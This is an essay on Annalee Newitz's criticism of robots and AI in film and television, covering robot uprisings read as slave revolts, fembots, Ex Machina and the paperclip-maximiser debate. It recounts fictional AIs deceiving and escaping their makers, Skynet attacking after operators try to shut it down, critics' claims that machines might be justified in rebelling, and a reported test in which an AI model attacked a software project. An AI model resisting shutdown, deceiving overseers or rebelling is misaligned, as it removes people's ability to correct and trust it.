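# Annalee Newitz on AI and robots in film and television

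## Newitz's criticism and the films and series it discusses

Annalee Newitz is an American science journalist and novelist who also writes and talks about robots and artificial intelligence in film and television. Newitz interprets the robot uprising, a plot in which machines revolt against the people they were built to serve, as a slave revolt. They see fembots, robots made to look and act like women and usually both desirable and dangerous, as the latest form of an old figure, the deadly woman. In both readings, Newitz treats the machine as a person whom humans are trying to control.

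### Where the criticism appeared

Newitz came to journalism from literary scholarship. Their doctorate, in English and American Studies at the University of California, Berkeley, was on monsters, psychopaths and capitalism in twentieth-century American popular culture, and it became a book, *Pretend We're Dead* (2006). In 2008 the company Gawker Media asked Newitz to start a blog about science and science fiction. This was io9, which Newitz edited until it merged with Gawker's technology site Gizmodo in 2015. At the end of that year they moved to the technology news site Ars Technica as tech culture editor. Newitz appears as io9's founder in Lightspeed's *Annalee Newitz*, an interview from around the release of their first novel in 2017, and as its co-founder on the website of Our Opinions Are Correct, the podcast they later made. The other co-founder was Charlie Jane Anders, a science fiction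 writer and Newitz's partner. (Interviews from before 2019 call Newitz "she"; they have used "they" since that year.)

In The World's radio interview *Annalee Newitz* (2014), Newitz, then at io9, argued that dystopian science fiction inspires people less than hopeful science fiction but influences them more. This influence gives science journalists a practical reason to care about killer robots in film. When Google bought Boston Dynamics, a company that built robots for the military, journalists immediately brought up Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

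Newitz edited io9 but did not write all of it, and a reader might easily credit Newitz with two of its reviews. Lynn Rapoport wrote the review of *Her*, titled *The A.I. uprising will be romantic, according to Spike Jonze's Her*. Rapoport found the film "uncomfortable rather than frightening" and thought it blurred the lines around personhood. The site's review of *Ex Machina*, titled *Ex Machina Proves Science Fiction Movies Can Be Smart AND Kick Your Ass*, is now on Gizmodo with an empty byline, so it cannot safely be credited to anyone. Its reviewer thought the director used the stock figure of the sexy robot to overturn viewers' expectations, a kinder verdict than the one Newitz gave a few years later.

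Newitz and Anders launched the podcast in March 2018, and Reactor's *Listen to Charlie Jane Anders and Annalee Newitz's New Podcast* (2018) introduced it to science fiction readers in early April. It ran every two weeks until its final episode on 27 November 2025. In an accompanying note in *7 Years of Correct Opinions!*, Anders (2025) promised that listeners would hear from the pair again. Robots came up often. Podurama's *Our Opinions Are Correct* lists "Forced Feminization and Cute Robots" from February 2025 and a July 2025 episode on Murderbot, the security cyborg in Martha Wells's books and their television adaptation.

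Newitz also writes a column for *New Scientist* magazine that sometimes covers new kinds of robot. They gave several interviews around the August 2025 release of *Automatic Noodle*, their novella about four robots who open a restaurant. In June 2026 they became editor-in-chief of a revived *Starlog*, a science fiction magazine that first appeared in 1976. Reactor's *STARLOG Reveals What Fans Can Expect From The New Magazine* (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the date of the first print issue.

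Much of the evidence for Newitz's views is spoken rather than written. The fullest statement is the podcast's fifth episode, "Fear of robots", which Newitz and Anders recorded in 2018, just after *Westworld* had returned to television. It is a conversation of about forty minutes between two people who know each other very well, with many jokes and interruptions, and they often finish each other's thoughts. Newitz makes a claim about every uprising film they can think of, then immediately thinks of an exception. They place the fembot thriller *Eve of Destruction* in the 1980s, though it reached cinemas in 1991. None of this discredits the ideas, but the episode is less polished than a finished essay would be, and anyone quoting it has to check who is speaking.

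Interviews can also distort Newitz's views. In *In "Automatic Noodle," The Robots Run The Restaurant*, a 2025 interview with Lamar, a former io9 colleague, Newitz complained that robots of the future are "always The Terminator basically", apart from the likeable machine in *Interstellar*. In 2018, however, Newitz had spoken warmly of R2-D2 and argued that screen robots were winning more and more sympathy. The later remark is best read as that of an exasperated novelist explaining why their own robots are different. *Person of Interest left us with a fascinating new way of looking at AI*, an essay published by Ars Technica in 2016, is a written argument by Newitz alone.

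### The stories

The oldest of the works is *R.U.R.* ("Rossum's Universal Robots"), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, first staged in 1921. In it, a factory makes artificial workers out of synthetic organic matter and sells them around the world. The workers rise up and kill almost every human being. The play gave other languages the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*. Anders translates this as "work" on the podcast, while The Conversation's *AI slaves* uses the harsher "forced labour". The difference matters a good deal when the uprising is read as a story about slavery.

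*The Terminator* (1984) begins after Skynet, a defence computer built for the American military, has started a nuclear war. Skynet is hunting down the survivors, and it sends a machine in human form, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, back to 1984 to murder Sarah Connor before she can give birth to the leader of the human resistance. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a machine of the same model protects her son, and the audience learns that Skynet launched its missiles after its operators panicked and tried to shut it down.

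In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), Theodore Twombly is a lonely man who writes other people's intimate letters for a living. He installs a new operating system with an artificial intelligence that calls itself Samantha, and the two fall in love. Samantha has no body and learns far faster than any human. In the end, she and all the other operating systems leave.

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2015), a young programmer named Caleb visits the remote compound of his employer, Nathan, to judge whether a robot named Ava has a mind. Ava lives in a cell and talks to Caleb through thick glass. During a power cut, when Nathan cannot listen, she warns him not to trust Nathan. The Rumpus' *The Saturday Rumpus Review of Ex Machina* (2015) recounts this scene in detail. Ava persuades Caleb to help her escape. Nathan dies, and Ava leaves the compound with Caleb locked inside.

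HBO's *Westworld* (2016–2022) is set at first in a theme park modelled on the Old West. Its robots, the hosts, believe they are human, and paying guests may do anything they like to them. According to *Westworld* in Slant Magazine, the guests have absolute freedom because the hosts have none. Technicians repair the hosts and wipe their memories after each round of abuse, until a few begin to remember. Faucheux's *Review of WESTWORLD, Seasons 2-3 (2016, TV)* (2021) describes how the awakened hosts Dolores, Maeve and Bernard take control of their fate in those seasons and seek vengeance and freedom.

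*Person of Interest*, which ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016, looked at first like a crime series. The programmer Harold Finch has built the Machine, a surveillance AI that draws on every camera, microphone and database it can reach. It predicts terrorist attacks for the government, and it also predicts ordinary murders in New York. Gizmodo's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction* explains that for these murders the Machine gives Finch and his partner, the former covert operative John Reese, only a social security number, which may belong to the victim or the killer. In later seasons, a hacker named Root comes to regard the Machine as a living being whom Finch has crippled, and a more ruthless AI called Samaritan competes with it for power.

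*Person of Interest* and *Her* do not come up in the 2018 conversation. Newitz discusses *Person of Interest* in an Ars Technica essay. Rapoport wrote the io9 review of *Her*, and the film serves here mostly as a comparison.

### How Newitz reads a robot story

Faced with a robot on screen, Newitz tends to ask which people it resembles and through whose eyes the audience sees it.

Newitz most often compares robots to people at work. On the podcast, after Anders remarked that work invades every corner of our lives, Newitz said that people become automatons in the workplace. They said it feels as though "your brain is being formatted to produce certain things", and you respond to certain people as if they deserved authority over you, whether or not they do. Newitz thought this was truer of office jobs than of the assembly line, because office workers have to give their brains over to tasks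 that are often boring or repetitive. Anders added the examples of shop assistants and customer service agents, who must choose from a few polite replies however rude the customer is.

Newitz also drew on economic history. The economist Brad DeLong had told them that the early industrial revolution was partly an attempt to make people behave like robots, after which employers could replace them with real ones. If DeLong is right, employers tried to make workers behave like robots before films compared the two, and a screenwriter who puts a robot to work in a factory or a brothel is drawing on that history.

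Anders best summed up the approach near the end of the episode, saying that stories about robots and AI are "at least partly talking about people". Newitz had said something similar a moment before, but about the prospect that humans will merge with their machines. They stated the principle clearly only later. In 2025, on KQED's *Exploited Robots and a Commitment to Community Populate 2060's San Francisco*, they called robots a metaphor for "how we think about people who are different from us". They went further in *Robot Futures with Annalee Newitz*, telling Worthington (2026) that arguments about AI often displace the arguments we really want to have about how we treat humans, and that the question of what to do with AI always comes up in the context of a workplace.

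In a single episode, Newitz and Anders connect robots with slaves, women, colonised peoples, people who are not neurotypical, and bored professionals; in the later interviews Newitz adds immigrants. A figure that can stand for so many groups may not tell us much about any of them. Near the end of the conversation, Newitz suggested that the fear of robots is a fear of any group that the workplace has excluded. That fits women in the professions well enough but fits slaves badly, since their owners forced them to work and denied them everything else. Having to work or behave on someone else's terms comes closer to describing what the groups share, and it also explains why bored professionals are among them.

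Newitz accepts that some of the fears are about technology as well as people. In 2018 they granted that automation may really take someone's job and that algorithms may really interfere in politics. In *Fear of robots*, the podcast's summary of the episode, Newitz raises the possibility that fantasies about robots get in the way of understanding the technology's true risks and rewards. The films therefore matter both as pictures of how people treat one another and as a bad guide to machines.

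Newitz's own sympathies show on the question of viewpoint. They said "I'm kind of robot-identified" on the podcast after Anders imagined robot police deciding when to shoot civilians. Newitz replied that robots might do the job better than people, being quicker and perhaps less biased, but then partly retracted this because algorithms can be just as biased as the people who make them. The remark was a quip about policing more than a theory of film, but it agrees with what Newitz says elsewhere in the episode, including that as a child they really wanted to be R2-D2.

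Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) is the clearest example. Its stories are about robots bound by the Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot not to harm humans, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Newitz considers the laws from the robot's side, rather than as the safety device most readers remember, and sees rules that no living creature would choose, because living creatures put their own survival first. The laws also conflict, which drives the robots mad: "we've literally been driving robots insane by trying to program them to obey us." Newitz regards the 2004 film with Will Smith, in which robots gang up on humanity, as a crude reversal of Asimov's stories.

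Later in the same conversation, though, Newitz uses *I, Robot* as the example of an outside view. Newitz says the audience sits with the psychologist and looks in at a malfunctioning robot, whereas in *Ex Machina*, *Westworld* and the television series *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles* we feel the malfunction from within, together with the faults of the world that caused it. The two accounts of Asimov are compatible, since a writer can pity a robot without taking its point of view. *Westworld* uses both perspectives. The New Republic's *Westworld's Trigger Warnings* describes the opening, in which a worried programmer questions a malfunctioning robot. That scene is almost exactly Asimov's, but the series then spends much of its time with the robots.

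Anders raised the first *Terminator* as a difficult case. The audience sees through the machine's eyes, and even sees the drop-down menu it uses to choose its replies to people, but is not meant to feel sorry for it. Sharing a character's view is evidently not enough to produce sympathy. Viewers must also believe that things can go badly for the character, and the 1984 Terminator has no stake in anything except its mission. Newitz answered with *Terminator 2*, in which Sarah Connor judges the machine to be the best father her son could have. But that film creates sympathy mostly by changing what the machine does, rather than by showing its point of view.

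Newitz's two questions conflict somewhat. If a robot stands for an office worker or a slave, it hardly matters that it is a machine. But if the robot is someone in its own right, whose interests may differ from ours, then treating it as a picture of human workers ignores what it thinks and wants. Newitz closed the 2018 episode by hoping that if strong AI (Newitz's term for a machine with a mind comparable to a person's) ever appears, people will ask it what it thinks and how it feels "instead of just projecting wildly onto it". Newitz's own readings are also projections, though more generous ones. Newitz could reply that there was nobody to ask in 2018, because the fears in these films, as they said in the same closing remarks, concern something that does not exist yet.

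## Robot uprisings as slave revolts

Newitz has been making versions of the argument that robot uprisings are slave revolts for twenty years. The plainest version is in a 2018 conversation with Anders. People build robots to be "our happy slaves, or at least to be our obedient slaves". Storytellers then make these robots "basically people", who may walk or express themselves differently but have minds equal to ours. No thinking being would be a happy slave, so the robots revolt.

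On this account, robots revolt because their buyers want a worker with enough of a mind to do a person's job but none of the wishes that usually come with a mind. Beth Singler made a similar point in The Conversation in 2018, arguing that talk of robot servants leads to fears of rebellion because "we understand servitude as antithetical to minds".

Newitz notes that *R.U.R.*, though a European play, became very popular in the United States, which had abolished slavery only a generation or two before the play appeared. Newitz thinks the memory of real slavery has haunted American robot stories ever since. The dates are about right, since the play was first staged fifty-six years after abolition in 1865, but they don't establish what audiences saw in it. Singler notes that *robota* can also mean "serf", which points to a European history of bondage. According to Red Wedge, a left-wing arts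 magazine, working-class audiences at the time tended to identify with the robots. They were presumably thinking about their own jobs, and a robot rebellion may have pleased them more than it frightened them.

There is better evidence for Newitz from later decades, when some Americans openly compared robots to slaves and even used the comparison as a sales pitch. Singler quotes 1950s advertising that recalls Lincoln freeing the slaves and then promises that "by 1965, slavery will be back!", this time with robots and without a civil war. Abnet's cultural history, *The American Robot*, has a chapter titled "Building the Slaves of Tomorrow".

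### The version in *Pretend We're Dead*

Newitz (2006), in *Pretend We're Dead*, interpreted a century of American monsters, from serial killers to zombies, as pictures of what capitalism does to people. According to Moreman's (2010) review, the chapter on robots, "Robots: Love Machines of the World Unite", considers only robots that are alive, or at least sentient. Newitz argues that these robots blur the line between consent and compulsion. Their programming partly enslaves them, just as modern people are not entirely free to decide what work they do. This argument compares robots to modern employees, whereas the 2018 argument relies on American slavery.

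Moreman objected that Newitz had chosen the examples to fit the theory. If a critic considers only robots that are clearly people, the robots' work will look like human bondage. The objection also applies to the 2018 version, which begins with robots that their writers have already made into people. In *Capitalist Horrors*, a mostly admiring review, Hantke raised a related concern that reading monsters as allegories risks making the book's picture of capitalism as simple as the one in the horror films.

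Still, the idea about programming helps with a gap in the later argument, the case of a robot built to enjoy serving. In *Silicon Valley vs. Science Fiction*, a 2023 episode of Our Opinions Are Correct, Anders reads a passage on this possibility from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom suggests that investors could create "voluntary slaves" by copying the most compliant machine workers, who would hand back any spare income to their owners. He also doubts that it matters much whether machine workers are slaves or wage labourers if both earn only enough to survive. Newitz and Anders are appalled, and Newitz replies that Bostrom has left out that slavery means being imprisoned and forced to work against your will.

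That is a good answer to the comparison with wage labour, but it does not address the machine that works willingly. The 2006 chapter has a better reply, which is that the programming is itself a form of bondage if someone else designed the robot's wishes for their own benefit. Such a robot would never revolt, though, so Newitz can condemn its owners but needs some further reason to expect an uprising.

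Newitz also uses the word "slavery" more loosely elsewhere. In 2026 they said to Worthington that always being told what you can do is "basically slavery". That description would fit many employees, and it blurs the distinction that Newitz had accused Bostrom of ignoring.

### How well the films fit

Other critics have read robot stories in the same way. Popular Science's *Rise, O Machines* (2014) argues, more narrowly, that Hollywood's best robot stories are about slavery. Its examples include the replicants of *Blade Runner*, manufactured people who spend their short lives as soldiers and sex slaves, and HAL, the computer in *2001*, which learns that the crew can switch it off. The essay compares the Cylons' genocide in *Battlestar Galactica* with Nat Turner's rebellion of 1831, in which slaves in Virginia killed 57 white people. The comparison is meant to explain the rage behind the massacres,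 not to excuse them. Kanta Dihal goes further in her chapter *Enslaved Minds*, which compares *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* with the long history of slave revolts and suggests that intelligent machines might be justified in rebelling, as human slaves were.

The films that Newitz discusses fit the pattern of a slave revolt less neatly. In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), an inventor gives a robot the face of Maria, a gentle woman whom the city's workers trust, and the robot stirs them to revolt. Newitz calls the film "weirdly anti-union", because the evil robot leads the uprising, while the real Maria cares deeply about the poor but would never lead one. The oppressed workers are human, and the robot is not seeking its own freedom. The city's ruler wanted to use it to discredit Maria. The film supports Newitz's broader remark that early robot stories were about revolution, for good or ill.

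In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have conquered humanity and use people as batteries. Newitz admits that this is "completely dumb" if taken realistically, and Anders pointed out that chihuahuas would have worked just as well. Newitz still likes it as a metaphor, in which the roles are reversed and human bodies work for machines. The film doesn't say who attacked first. *The Animatrix* (2003), a set of animated companion films, fills in the history with a story very close to Čapek's, in which people mistreat their robot servants and a war follows.

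Newitz uses *Blade Runner 2049* (2017) to illustrate a different fear, that robots will take our jobs and leave us poor. They praise its portrayal of mass unemployment, with children sorting rubbish in a giant dump that used to be San Diego. Oddly, they do not mention that the film's replicants are slaves, or that some of them are preparing to revolt. The two fears are closely related, because an employer who can buy workers has little reason to bargain with free ones. Nussbaum (2018), in *A Political History of the Future*, finds a similar idea in Newitz's novel *Autonomous*, where plentiful robot labour changes what freedom means.

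*WALL-E* (2008) has hardly any slave revolt in it. Newitz first describes it as a story in which robots turn people into pets, then notes that the people did this to themselves. The robots are the only good characters left, and they care for the humans and the Earth. WALL-E is still compacting rubbish long after everyone has gone, and seems fairly content. In *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution*, Noah Berlatsky thinks that robots generally stand for enslaved people, and that the loyal ones recall Jim Crow-era stories about happy servants. On this reading, *WALL-E* is a slavery story after all. But if contented robots and furious robots are both slaves, slavery alone cannot explain why the furious ones revolt.

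*Terminator 2* raises a similar difficulty. Newitz calls its fatherly Terminator "completely rehabilitated", but the human resistance has reprogrammed him and he has to obey Sarah Connor's son, so the ideal father is also an ideal servant. He defies the boy most seriously at the end, when he has himself destroyed against the boy's orders. A critic could base a slavery reading of the film on that scene, though Newitz does not.

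### Harm without a grievance

Newitz themself raised the most important exception to the slave-revolt pattern, Skynet. They said it "really has only been programmed to do one thing, which is to kill", so that is all it wants when it comes to life. The podcast then plays the clip about the attempted shutdown, which suggests that Skynet is also defending itself, but this is still very different from a worker rising against its owners.

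Popular Science accepts that Skynet's attack is "nothing personal", but describes the *Terminator* films as oppression stories with the roles reversed. It says much the same of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, comparing the computer that takes over the world for humanity's own good to a plantation owner. The comparison has some merit, but a critic who can cast the machine as either slave or master can fit almost any film into the theory, so each film that fits is weaker evidence for it.

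Newitz went on to compare Skynet with a worry among AI researchers, calling it the "nuclear war of paper clip paradigms". In Bostrom's thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns the whole world into paper clips. Nobody has mistreated the machine, but Bostrom and many others who worry about AI think a powerful machine could be dangerous simply because of its goals. People might be in its way, try to stop it, or be made of something it could use. In Elon Musk's version, the AI picks strawberries. Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, rejects this line of worry but describes it fairly. *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reproduces the opening of his essay, where he says that Musk is not necessarily worried about a malicious computer like Skynet.

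Anders objected in 2023 that an intelligent being would not interpret an instruction so literally. But the machine could understand what the factory owner meant and disregard it, because its designers gave it a goal of making paper clips and no goal of doing what the owner wanted. Bostrom makes this distinction in a TED talk clip included in the same episode of Our Opinions Are Correct. He wants an AI to use its intelligence to learn what people value, and he also wants its designers to motivate it to pursue those values. Newitz's summary, that superintelligent AI will be "born malevolent", leaves out what is distinctive about his view, because the paper clip machine has no ill will.

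Newitz was still more dismissive in 2026. They told Worthington that the paper clip scenario was "literally the dumbest science-fiction story ever", that it would disappoint anyone as an episode of *The Twilight Zone*, and that it was not going to happen. It probably would make a poor episode, because screenwriters need characters with motives. Anders said in a 2023 discussion with Newitz that fictional computers try to kill people because it makes for an interesting story. Films will therefore contain more resentful machines than indifferent ones, whatever the real risks are.

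A machine can do harm without a slave's motive for revolt. In *WALL-E*, the ship's autopilot keeps humanity away from Earth because of an old order from the head of the company. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an account of a test in which an AI model attacked a real software project, which is evidence of harmful conduct but not of a wish for freedom. Newitz gives a good reason to think that bondage could make a thinking machine rebel, but does not show that a machine without a grievance would be safe.

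The two views also call for different remedies. If the problem is slavery, people should stop owning machines that can think. But freeing the paper clip machine wouldn't solve the problem, because it would just keep making paper clips. Bostrom would build a machine that shares human values from the start. Newitz sees this kind of project as a plan "to figure out how to enslave them effectively". That criticism is unfair if the machine is a tool, but it is a serious objection if the machine is a person, because its makers would have chosen its wishes for it.

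### Corporations and hype

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) argued that people find the indifferent machine frightening because technology bosses imagine a machine that will stop at nothing, which is how they run their companies. In a phrase quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017), they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Newitz recommended the essay on the podcast, just after joking that replacing "robot" with "corporation" gives you every cyberpunk novel ever written.

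Newitz cites Chiang to support the idea that many fears of robots are really fears of something else, but they disagree about what. Newitz interprets the robots in *R.U.R.* as workers, while Chiang, in his essay, interprets AI as the company. They could both be right about different stories, and Chiang's reading suits the paper clip machine much better, since a company can also pursue one aim with no regard for anyone in its way.

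Neither reading is evidence about whether the danger is real. Scott Alexander's reply to Chiang, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), uses the example of fusion power. Fusion plants would resemble stars in many ways, but nobody concludes from this that they will never be built. Similarly, a fear of AI may draw on guilt about slavery or dislike of corporations and still be justified.

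By 2023 Newitz was more interested in who profits from the fear. They argued that science fiction had become part of the hype around AI, citing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI said it wanted artificial general intelligence, which it defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, to help humanity flourish. It also said it would treat the risks as existential. Newitz wondered why a company would promote its product by saying it might cause the apocalypse, and concluded that "the paranoia is the marketing", because danger makes the product seem important, excites investors and lets the researchers present themselves as saviours. Anders suggested a more generous motive, that people who think such a machine is inevitable may feel obliged to build it carefully themselves. Both motives may well be present, and the warning could be true even if the company profits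 from it.

The argument also depended on ChatGPT being unimpressive. At the time, Newitz called it "just a chat bot that can write extremely incorrect essays". This was a reasonable complaint about the chatbots of early 2023, but AI has improved a great deal since then. Newitz's tone has also changed a little. In 2026 they told Madrigal and Sloan, in *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz*, that they had heard many accounts of Anthropic's products helping people develop software.

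In the same interview, Newitz applied the slavery argument to real companies, saying that the business model of most firms that make large language models is to try "to build people and then buy and sell them". Newitz is not convinced, however, that today's models are people. Newitz and Worthington also pointed out that AI executives contradict themselves by describing the future machine as both a god that will save us and a product to own and sell. This is a fair criticism of the sales pitch. But nobody can simply decide that a real machine is a person, as a writer can with a robot in a film, so Newitz's argument about real machines is conditional. If a company did create a person, selling that person would be slavery, which is a good moral warning but not a prediction of a revolt.

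The slavery reading is more useful for understanding how people treat the human workers around the machines. Singler observes that people are so used to the idea of mechanical servants that they sometimes assume a machine is doing a job when a human is. In *Surrogate Humanity*, Atanasoski and Vora (2019) study robots and AI as stand-ins for human workers in a labour system that depends on racial inequality. In the 2023 episode, Anders described a *Time* investigation into workers in Kenya who earned about $1.30 to $2 an hour for keeping violent and hateful material out of ChatGPT's answers. Users could easily mistake the work of these badly paid people for the machine's own, though the workers were not slaves in the strict sense that Newitz had used against Bostrom.

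## Female robots and Ex Machina

Many digital assistants have a woman's name and voice. Newitz asked why in *Why Is My Digital Assistant So Creepy?*, a column they wrote for Gizmodo while editor-in-chief. Siri, Cortana and Alexa did much the same jobs, such as playing music and searching the internet, and Newitz found it weird that all three were women, though Newitz noted that Siri had also had a male version since 2013. Newitz doubted that the companies were selling a girlfriend, since straight women and gay men had to like the product too. They decided that a female voice offered submission. The ideal slave, they wrote, "would be like a mother to you" and would never rebel, because she loved you.

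The column is about female machines that obey, while on the podcast Newitz talks mostly about female machines that kill. The column mentions *Her* in passing, as a film that Siri inspired, but Newitz does not seem to have reviewed the film.

### From Stepford to Ava

Newitz defines a fembot as "just a machine that is sexy that can kill you". In 2018, Newitz and Anders traced the type back through the 1970s. As Anders remembers it, almost any unfamiliar woman on *The Bionic Woman* might lose her face and reveal clockwork underneath. Newitz thinks *The Stepford Wives* strongly influenced the decade's fembots.

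An essay in Strange Horizons retells The Stepford Wives, a 1972 novel by Ira Levin that became a film in 1975. Joanna Eberhart and her husband Walter, both supporters of women's liberation, move to a small town in Connecticut where the wives seem to care only about keeping house. The men of the town have murdered their wives and replaced them with lifelike robots. Walter joins the men's club and soon starts calling Joanna hysterical and complaining that she doesn't wear enough lipstick. The robots are attractive, and near the end of the film Joanna's own double advances on her with a stocking in its hands, so they meet Newitz's definition. But they act on the husbands' behalf and show no wishes of their own, and a viewer's sympathy goes to the women they replace.

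In Newitz's account, the robot in *Eve of Destruction* kills because of trauma, though she looks like a malfunctioning weapon. Her mind is a copy of the mind of a scientist who had survived a rape. When men see an attractive woman, call her a bitch and proposition her, she reacts as a traumatised victim might and kills them.

This explanation differs from the slave revolt because the robot, as Newitz describes her, is not avenging anything her owners did to her. Her grievance came with the mind copied from another woman, and she takes it out on whoever insults her. Newitz would like to see the film remade as "a straight-up rape revenge film", in which the robot goes after the men responsible. That would give the violence a proper target, and the audience would no longer have to see her as mad. It would also make her the instrument of someone else's revenge, however just, unless the script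 gave her a say in it. The conversation didn't address this and moved on to a joke about adding a robot to the cast of *Sweet/Vicious*, a television series about two students who punish rapists.

Newitz thinks that *Ex Machina*, the last of these films, subverts the fembot trope in some ways, but they also call it "a hundred percent in line with the idea of a deadly woman". The two judgments are compatible if the first is about the audience and the second about the plot. Ava charms Caleb into freeing her and then abandons him, which makes her a familiar type from film noir. But Newitz thinks we sympathise with her a lot more than we did with the robots of Stepford.

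In *Episode 149* of the podcast (2024), Newitz and Anders returned to the film while discussing the Turing test with their guests, the AI researchers Alex Hanna and Emily M. Bender. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Hanna pointed out that Alan Turing's 1950 paper begins with a different game, in which the judge has to tell a man from a woman. Newitz loved this and said that now we know where the fembot comes from. They described *Ex Machina* as a film about a man interviewing a woman to see whether she can pass, and said that whether she is artificial or real is "obviously a very gendered question". Anders agreed that people always treat femininity as artificial.

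This doesn't work as history. The robot Maria in *Metropolis* is twenty-three years older than Turing's paper, and in 2018 Newitz had traced the fembot to that film. Their other example, *Blade Runner*, is also weaker than it looks. Harrison Ford's character does test a woman, but the film opens with a different examiner testing a male replicant. The point about *Ex Machina* holds. Caleb can see from the start that Ava is a machine, so he can't really be running Turing's test, as Newitz more or less admits. They say he is testing her "for realism", which largely means how realistic she is as a woman.

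### Whether sympathy changes the figure

Some critics think the film does much more than make a stereotype likeable. Velmet and Jonsson (2015), in *Feminus Ex Machina*, argue that it plays with the old types of android "only to upend them". They grant that Ava at first seems to combine those types. Nathan took her face and figure from Caleb's pornography history, and the film invites us to see her by turns as a damsel in distress and a predator. But its sympathies gradually move from the men to her. Velmet and Jonsson think we side with her because both men ignore the fact that she is a person, not because she shows any warmth. *The Right to Choose*, in Reverse Shot, argues that flirting and lying are easy to imitate, and that Ava comes close to being human because she has her own reasons for doing both.

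Whether this overturns the fembot depends largely on how one judges Caleb. Few viewers will mourn Nathan, and if Ava had killed only him, the film would be an escape story. She becomes a femme fatale by abandoning the man who helped her. Velmet and Jonsson have little pity for Caleb, who agrees to examine her, asks her hardly anything and mostly talks about himself. Laurie Penny, writing in the New Statesman in 2016, regards both men as owners and therefore obstacles.

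In her 2016 review of *Ex Machina* on her blog, Wrong Questions, Nussbaum says Caleb doesn't really deserve his fate, yet she gives the most damaging evidence against him. Kyoko, Nathan's silent servant, is also a robot. Caleb watches Nathan insult and degrade her, and it never occurs to him that she might be a machine or a slave. Nussbaum argues that Nathan's AI therefore passes the Turing test within a day of Caleb's arrival, because he finds it easy to believe that a woman, and perhaps an Asian woman in particular, would put up with such treatment.

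That is a good reason to think less of Caleb, but hardly enough to justify letting him starve. In *Her*, Samantha also outgrows a man who thinks of her as his, and she simply leaves. Leaving is easier for her because she has no cell to break out of, but Garland still chose the older ending when he could have let Ava go without trapping Caleb.

Other reviewers saw nothing to praise. MaryAnn (2015), in *Ex Machina movie review*, calls Ava a "damselbot in distress" and finds the film's division of men into types cartoonish. cléo's *Can I Fuck This?* argues more specifically that the film makes the sexbot cliché part of its test for a mind, so that a character's ability to have sex comes to matter more than whether it is human.

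Newitz's idea that *Ex Machina* wins sympathy by taking the robot's point of view also has a problem. Nussbaum rightly finds that the film gives us no access to Ava's thoughts. It comes closest when Ava, newly covered in skin, studies her body in a mirror, and even then we can't tell what being a woman means to her. We can pity a prisoner without knowing her mind, which is roughly what Velmet and Jonsson describe. But a deadly woman is usually someone whose mind the hero can't read, so Ava stays close to that type.

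The film is also selective in its sympathy. Nussbaum notes that Ava is white and nearly all the androids before her are not. They are naked, while Ava wears demure clothes. Kyoko sacrifices herself to help kill Nathan, and Ava takes skin from an Asian android and leaves as a white woman. Newitz did not mention Kyoko in 2018, though the character strengthens their case. Garland may intend her as an indictment of Nathan, but the film gives her wishes almost as little attention as he does. DeFalco, in *What do sex robots want?*, is similarly mixed on a group of works that includes *Ex Machina*, arguing that they assert the sex robot's agency but "largely reinscribe the humanist hierarchies" that denied it in the first place.

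Newitz's double judgment therefore holds up fairly well, although their definition almost guarantees half of it, since any attractive female robot who fights back will be sexy and able to kill. Ava is dangerous because of what Nathan has done to her, which is a real change from a woman who is dangerous by nature. But the audience still sees a beautiful machine that lies to a man and destroys him. Viewers who already suspect women of this will find little in the last ten minutes to change their minds.

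### Femininity and work

Near the end of the 2018 episode, Anders said that much of our fear of robots is "a fear of femininity" and of its intrusion into work, power and control. She meant this to cover more than robots with women's bodies. In "The Robots of Death", her favourite *Doctor Who* story, a man who wants to be a robot puts on extra make-up, and to Anders he looks more and more like a girl, though he still speaks in a male monotone. Newitz agreed about femininity and said that the fembot "just will not die", but extended the idea to any group shut out of the workplace. Newitz thought this explained why robot stories have so much to do with colonialism.

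Anders and Newitz disagree more than their friendly exchange suggests. Anders sees gender as close to the root of the fear, so even a male robot can provoke it. Newitz treats women as one of several excluded groups, and still did in 2026, when the mistreated groups Newitz listed to Worthington included immigrants, Indigenous people and women who want abortions.

Anders's version better explains why the fembot keeps coming back, but it fits HAL or the Terminator less well. According to Velmet and Jonsson, the classic screen robot was a hulking male machine, and male AIs stood for perfect reason, while the makers of female ones perfected only the body. Newitz's version covers more of these stories but doesn't explain why the outsider is so often a beautiful woman.

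*The Stepford Wives* seems to fit Anders's theory well, except that the villains are the ones who are afraid. Stepford once had a women's club, but it has disbanded by the time Joanna arrives. The husbands can't bear women with opinions and power, so they replace their wives with robots, and the audience fears the husbands.

Penny's essay suggests that robots may also be intruding on women's work. Women already do much of the work that people expect robots to take over, including nursing, secretarial work, housework and childcare. Britain's statistics office had just valued the unpaid work done at home at £1 trillion a year. Penny thinks designers prefer female machines for such work because users might be tempted to treat male ones as equals. On this view, which is close to what Newitz said about Siri, the female robot is more a cheap replacement for the secretary than an intruder in the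 office.

### Imposed gender and consent

Nussbaum doubts that feminism is the best place to start. She asks whether putting an AI in a body that looks female makes it a woman. Nathan and Caleb assume that Ava is a woman because of her looks and anatomy. Halfway through the film, Caleb asks why Nathan gave her sexuality when she could have been a grey box. Nussbaum thinks the question of Ava's gender has more to do with being transgender, though in reverse. Trans people feel their gender and then seek to embody it, whereas other people impose a gender on Ava, and on Samantha in *Her*. Nussbaum says that Ava is not a stand-in for a trans person, and she accepts that the film raises feminist issues. In her reading, the men force Ava to be a woman while having a very poor idea of what women are like, and Ava becomes the femme fatale of their nightmares.

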